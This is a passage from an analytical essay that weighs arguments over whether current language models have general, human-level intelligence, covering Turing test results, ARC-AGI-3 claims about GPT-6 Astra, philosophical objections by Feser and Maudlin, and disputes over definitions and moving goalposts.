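| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it is hard to believe that they doubled its intelligence. The persona seems only to have brought out an ability the model already had, which is imitating a particular sort of person.

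Interrogators evidently noticed a difference between the machine and the human, since they chose the machine 73% of the time, far more often than chance, but they took that difference as a sign of humanity. They rarely asked difficult questions, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their reasons were more often about style than about how much the other party knew, and one interrogator picked GPT-4.5 because it "had human vibes".

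The study is well designed for what it measures. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, repeated the experiment on a second group of people, and included ELIZA to check that interrogators weren't just guessing. They describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, which matters a great deal for fraud. The test is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. But Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it, because they also cite the olympiad problems.

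### Whether behaviour is enough

Several replies dispute premises 3 and 4, which let us judge machines by their behaviour because we judge people that way. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without any need to invoke intelligence.

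An explanation of how something works can be compatible with a description of what it does. An engineer can explain every output of a pocket calculator in terms of its circuits, and the calculator is still adding. If neuroscientists explained all of a woman's behaviour by the firing of her neurons, nobody would conclude that she had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that we got the concept of intelligence from people, so people count as intelligent whatever neuroscience discovers. But that doesn't explain why having a known mechanism should disqualify anything else.

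Engineers know what they trained a model to do, but they know much less about how the trained network does it. Leon Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating machines differently, in comments that appear in both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* When we see a person solve a problem, we also know that she has a human brain, grew up and went to school, which is evidence about how she produced the answer. Similarly, a shopper can recognise a real apple at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows someone has been filling the shop with imitations. Applying a stricter test to machines can therefore be good reasoning rather than prejudice.

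Chen and colleagues could accept this and still reach their conclusion, because a closer look at an apple might confirm that it is real. A closer look at a language model would mean giving it new problems, changing irrelevant details and examining its internal workings. Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could establish intelligence. He imagines a machine that looks up a sensible reply to every possible conversation in an enormous table. It would behave perfectly, though nobody would call it intelligent.

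The lookup table shows that a system could, in principle, behave intelligently without being intelligent. It is less informative about real models. Suppose an interrogator sends four messages, and each could be any of a million sentences. The table would need 10²⁴ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. A model that holds a sensible conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, and says language models prove that an unintelligent system doesn't have to be that big. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

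### Feser's real and imitation gold

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, starts with premise 2. He has three complaints about the article's account of intelligence:

- It is circular, because a "cognitive" task is usually just a task that requires intelligence.
- It is too broad. Someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't tell it from pyrite, and someone who defines intelligence by performance can't tell it from imitation.
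- It lists things that intelligent beings can do, such as mathematics and science, instead of saying what intelligence is. Feser's own view is that it consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another.

Chen and colleagues could reply that they are reasoning from clear cases, which doesn't require a strict definition. Feser's example even supports them, since people could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atoms, because gold bends under a hammer and pyrite shatters. A test of behaviour can likewise expose an imitation if it tests the right behaviour. Feser's objection is fair against a casual five-minute chat, but less so against a varied set of unfamiliar problems.

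His main objection, which doesn't depend on the tests, is that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so a better program can only produce a more convincing simulation. He compares AI to the stage magic of Penn and Teller, where we know that even the best sleight of hand can't produce real magic.

The comparison with sleight of hand has limited value, because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about which processes can produce intelligence. Neurons don't respond to meanings either; they respond to chemicals. Feser can accept this because he doesn't think matter alone explains human thought, but that claim is far more controversial than anything in the *Nature* article. It also means that no benchmark could test his position, since he could still call a machine a simulation if it did every job in the economy. An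 employer might reasonably decide that this distinction doesn't matter for her purposes.

### Whether success on many tasks adds up

Premise 5, that models have shown enough breadth and depth, faces a more practical objection. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, make it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, so passing many of them isn't evidence of integrated competence, the ability to cope when the situation is new, the information is uncertain or the goal changes.

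In research on how people and models judge the reliability of news sources, the two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently, even when told that the evidence was uncertain. A benchmark that counted correct verdicts would have missed this difference.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms have earned much from it. Both could be true even if machines were highly intelligent but firms had been slow to use them. They also say that models struggle with long tasks and depend heavily on human help, which described the systems of February 2026 better than those released later that year.

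Chen and colleagues could now cite Astra's results on *ARC-AGI-3*, which requires an agent to explore, learn the rules and plan. Astra did about as well as successful human players. Their critics could cite the agents that did all the engineering for two research papers but then failed because they committed too early to a poor approach. These results suggest that models can combine their abilities in small worlds with fixed rules, but do so less reliably on open-ended projects. More tests could settle this part of the dispute.

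### GPT-6 Astra and the word "AGI"

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score on *ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human level on it. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

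ARC Prize's two statements are consistent, because Kamradt was talking about one set of games and Knoop about intelligence in general. Other results from the same week show why one benchmark isn't enough. On the general index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, Astra scored the same as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks.

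Part of the dispute was factual. Many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the previous model's 7.8%, although the two had used different harnesses. *Fortune* found that five scores in OpenAI's post changed after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Companies should record such changes, but correcting all these figures wouldn't have settled whether Astra was AGI.

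Astra's result is mixed by the standards that Marcus and his co-authors set out in February. They asked for competence across many environments, reliability in new situations and the pursuit of a system's own goals. Astra's score is good evidence that it can handle new situations of one kind, but it is little evidence of competence in other environments. It is no evidence of lasting goals, because the games supply the goal. Chen and colleagues would reject the requirement for goals, since their oracle has none. Another benchmark result can't resolve that disagreement, because the two sides define intelligence differently.

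### Whether human intelligence is general

Premise 1, that people have general intelligence, looks like the safest. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it, though Yann LeCun had defended something close to that view in a December 2025 interview. He said that people are highly specialised, and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be good at everything, but that the brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people had invented chess and jumbo jets.

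LeCun answered with a counting argument. Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. With ten signals there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the brain could represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for responding to their signals.

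The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would need to learn. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would give them almost no weight, because it gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe. The argument shows that people aren't universal learners, which Hassabis had already conceded. But his own argument proves too little, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. A useful comparison with machines would measure how well and how quickly people learn the things they actually encounter.

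LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". The *Nature* argument can still hold with a small change. Chen concludes that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do. If people turn out to be specialised, the claim becomes that models are specialised to a similar extent.

### One scale or many

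The *Nature* argument assumes that a person, an alien and a machine could all have intelligence to some degree. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call this family of views realism in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity, so it makes sense to rank systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular way of life, with no common scale for comparing them. Many researchers hold views between the two.

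Pluralists cite desert ants as one example. An ant finds its way home by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem of finding a route. A pluralist replies that "finding a route" is our description, and that the ant faces a different problem because it is a different animal in a different place.

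Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every successful way of surviving counts as intelligence, almost every living thing is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist might do better to ask about other properties, such as whether a system is dangerous.

Pluralism is a convincing objection to ranking all minds on a single scale, but a less convincing one to comparing people and machines on a particular job, because the people who want the job done have already decided what counts as success. Someone who needs a contract translated can compare two translations without deciding whether the translators solved the same problem in some deeper sense.

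Some papers take positions in between. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects a single scale but keeps the idea of general intelligence. It argues that even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at something obvious without this proving that it lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ test score doesn't prove that an AI has broad abilities. *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related things, so the answer to the question in *Nature* may be yes in one sense and no in another.

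### What each claim takes for granted

Several of the best-known claims can be true together, because they compare different things.

| Claim | Tasks | People | Conditions | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: language models have general intelligence | Language, maths, science, practical and creative reasoning | An individual person, not the best in each field | Mostly text, with no penalty for the amount of training | An overall judgement, with no fixed threshold |
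| Jones and Bergen: GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test | Short text conversations | Undergraduates and online workers | Up to five minutes, with a persona | Share of games won, compared with 50% |
| Kamradt: Astra reached human level on *ARC-AGI-3* | Small unfamiliar games | The median of those who completed each level | The developer's memory features, unlimited thinking time | Moves per level, weighted and averaged |
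| Hendrycks and colleagues: GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | No test of physical skill | Sum of ten equal scores |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: no current system is AGI | A wide range of environments, including new ones | Not specified | Little human help | Failure on any core property is enough to disqualify |
| OpenAI's definition: AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Paid work | Workers, not further specified | High autonomy | More than half of the work, with no stated way to count it |

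The disagreements can be sorted by whether they would end if both sides had seen every possible test result. Those that would end are about facts, such as whether models become less reliable on unfamiliar problems and whether they detect when evidence is thin. The old dispute about whether models merely recombine their training data should also be factual, but a commenter at Leiter Reports points out that nobody has a good way to say what lies inside or outside a training set that includes much of the internet. Until someone does, the two sides can look at the same answer and disagree about whether it was new.

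Other disagreements are about what machines should be compared with. Another commenter there objects that Chen and colleagues excuse models from matching physicists at physics, because no person masters every field, but let them use far more memory, data and energy than any person has. He proposes comparing machines with people who have the same energy and space, and says that otherwise we are firing a projectile from a cannon and claiming to have achieved bird flight. His comparison would suit someone interested in efficiency, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and no leading model comes close. But using more energy doesn't rule out having an ability, since a passenger jet uses far more fuel than a goose and still flies. Neither comparison is wrong, and more data wouldn't settle which one to use.

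A third group of arguments concerns what intelligence is. Feser and Chen could agree on every score and on what to compare the machine against, and still disagree about whether it was thinking.

### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of changing the standard once a machine passes a test, by saying that the test never measured intelligence. Sceptics sometimes do this to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, but sometimes they are right about the test.

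Chess is a case where changing the standard for machine intelligence was justified. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he said he had believed that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He moved the goalposts after the machine succeeded, but he had stated his prediction publicly and he admitted that it had failed. His reason for changing was also easy to check. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so playing chess well evidently didn't require general intelligence.

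The Turing test is less clear-cut. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Interrogators in the 2025 study correctly identified GPT-4.5 27% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a persona and 64% of the time when it wasn't. Both figures meet his prediction, about 25 years late. People who accepted the test for decades and then rejected it in 2025 should explain why.

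Many critics had never accepted the Turing test, though. By the 1960s, philosophers were arguing that judges are too easy to fool. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) referred to the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" when GPT-4's best result was 49.7%, compared with 66% for people. Their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, again found that style and social manner mattered more to passing than intelligence in the traditional sense. Jones and Bergen therefore had evidence against the test before any model beat real people at it. Objecting that early is one of the best signs that a critic isn't just avoiding the result.

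It also helps to apply the new standard to people. Almost everyone would fail a test that required revolutionary discoveries, so such a test may be useful for superhuman intelligence but can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence. Requiring a machine to remember a correction for a few days is reasonable, because nearly every new employee can do it.

A replacement test should also be one that a machine could pass. ARC Prize does well here. It published *ARC-AGI-3* with a scoring rule and reported Astra's success six months later, although it had expected people to remain more efficient. Its rule for recognizing AGI is harder to assess. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI is here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This sets the same standard for every machine in advance. But someone can always say that the right task hasn't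 been invented yet, so the rule needs a limit, such as a year of serious attempts by independent designers.

People who think that AGI has arrived can also change the standard, by lowering it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that commercial incentives have since encouraged weaker definitions based on benchmarks or economic value. But the economic definition is not new. Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, two years before the Legg and Hutter paper that they treat as the original standard. Their criticism is still reasonable when a company chooses its definition after seeing which tests its model passes.

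The *Nature* article has a related weakness. Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and they accept human-like errors, slow learning and a lack of independent goals. Even without an exact threshold, they could say which results would have led them to answer no. For example, they might have said in advance that a model lacks general intelligence if its scores collapse when someone rewrites familiar problems in unfamiliar terms. Before the next model comes out, their critics could likewise name a set of tasks, a group of people and a score that would change their minds.
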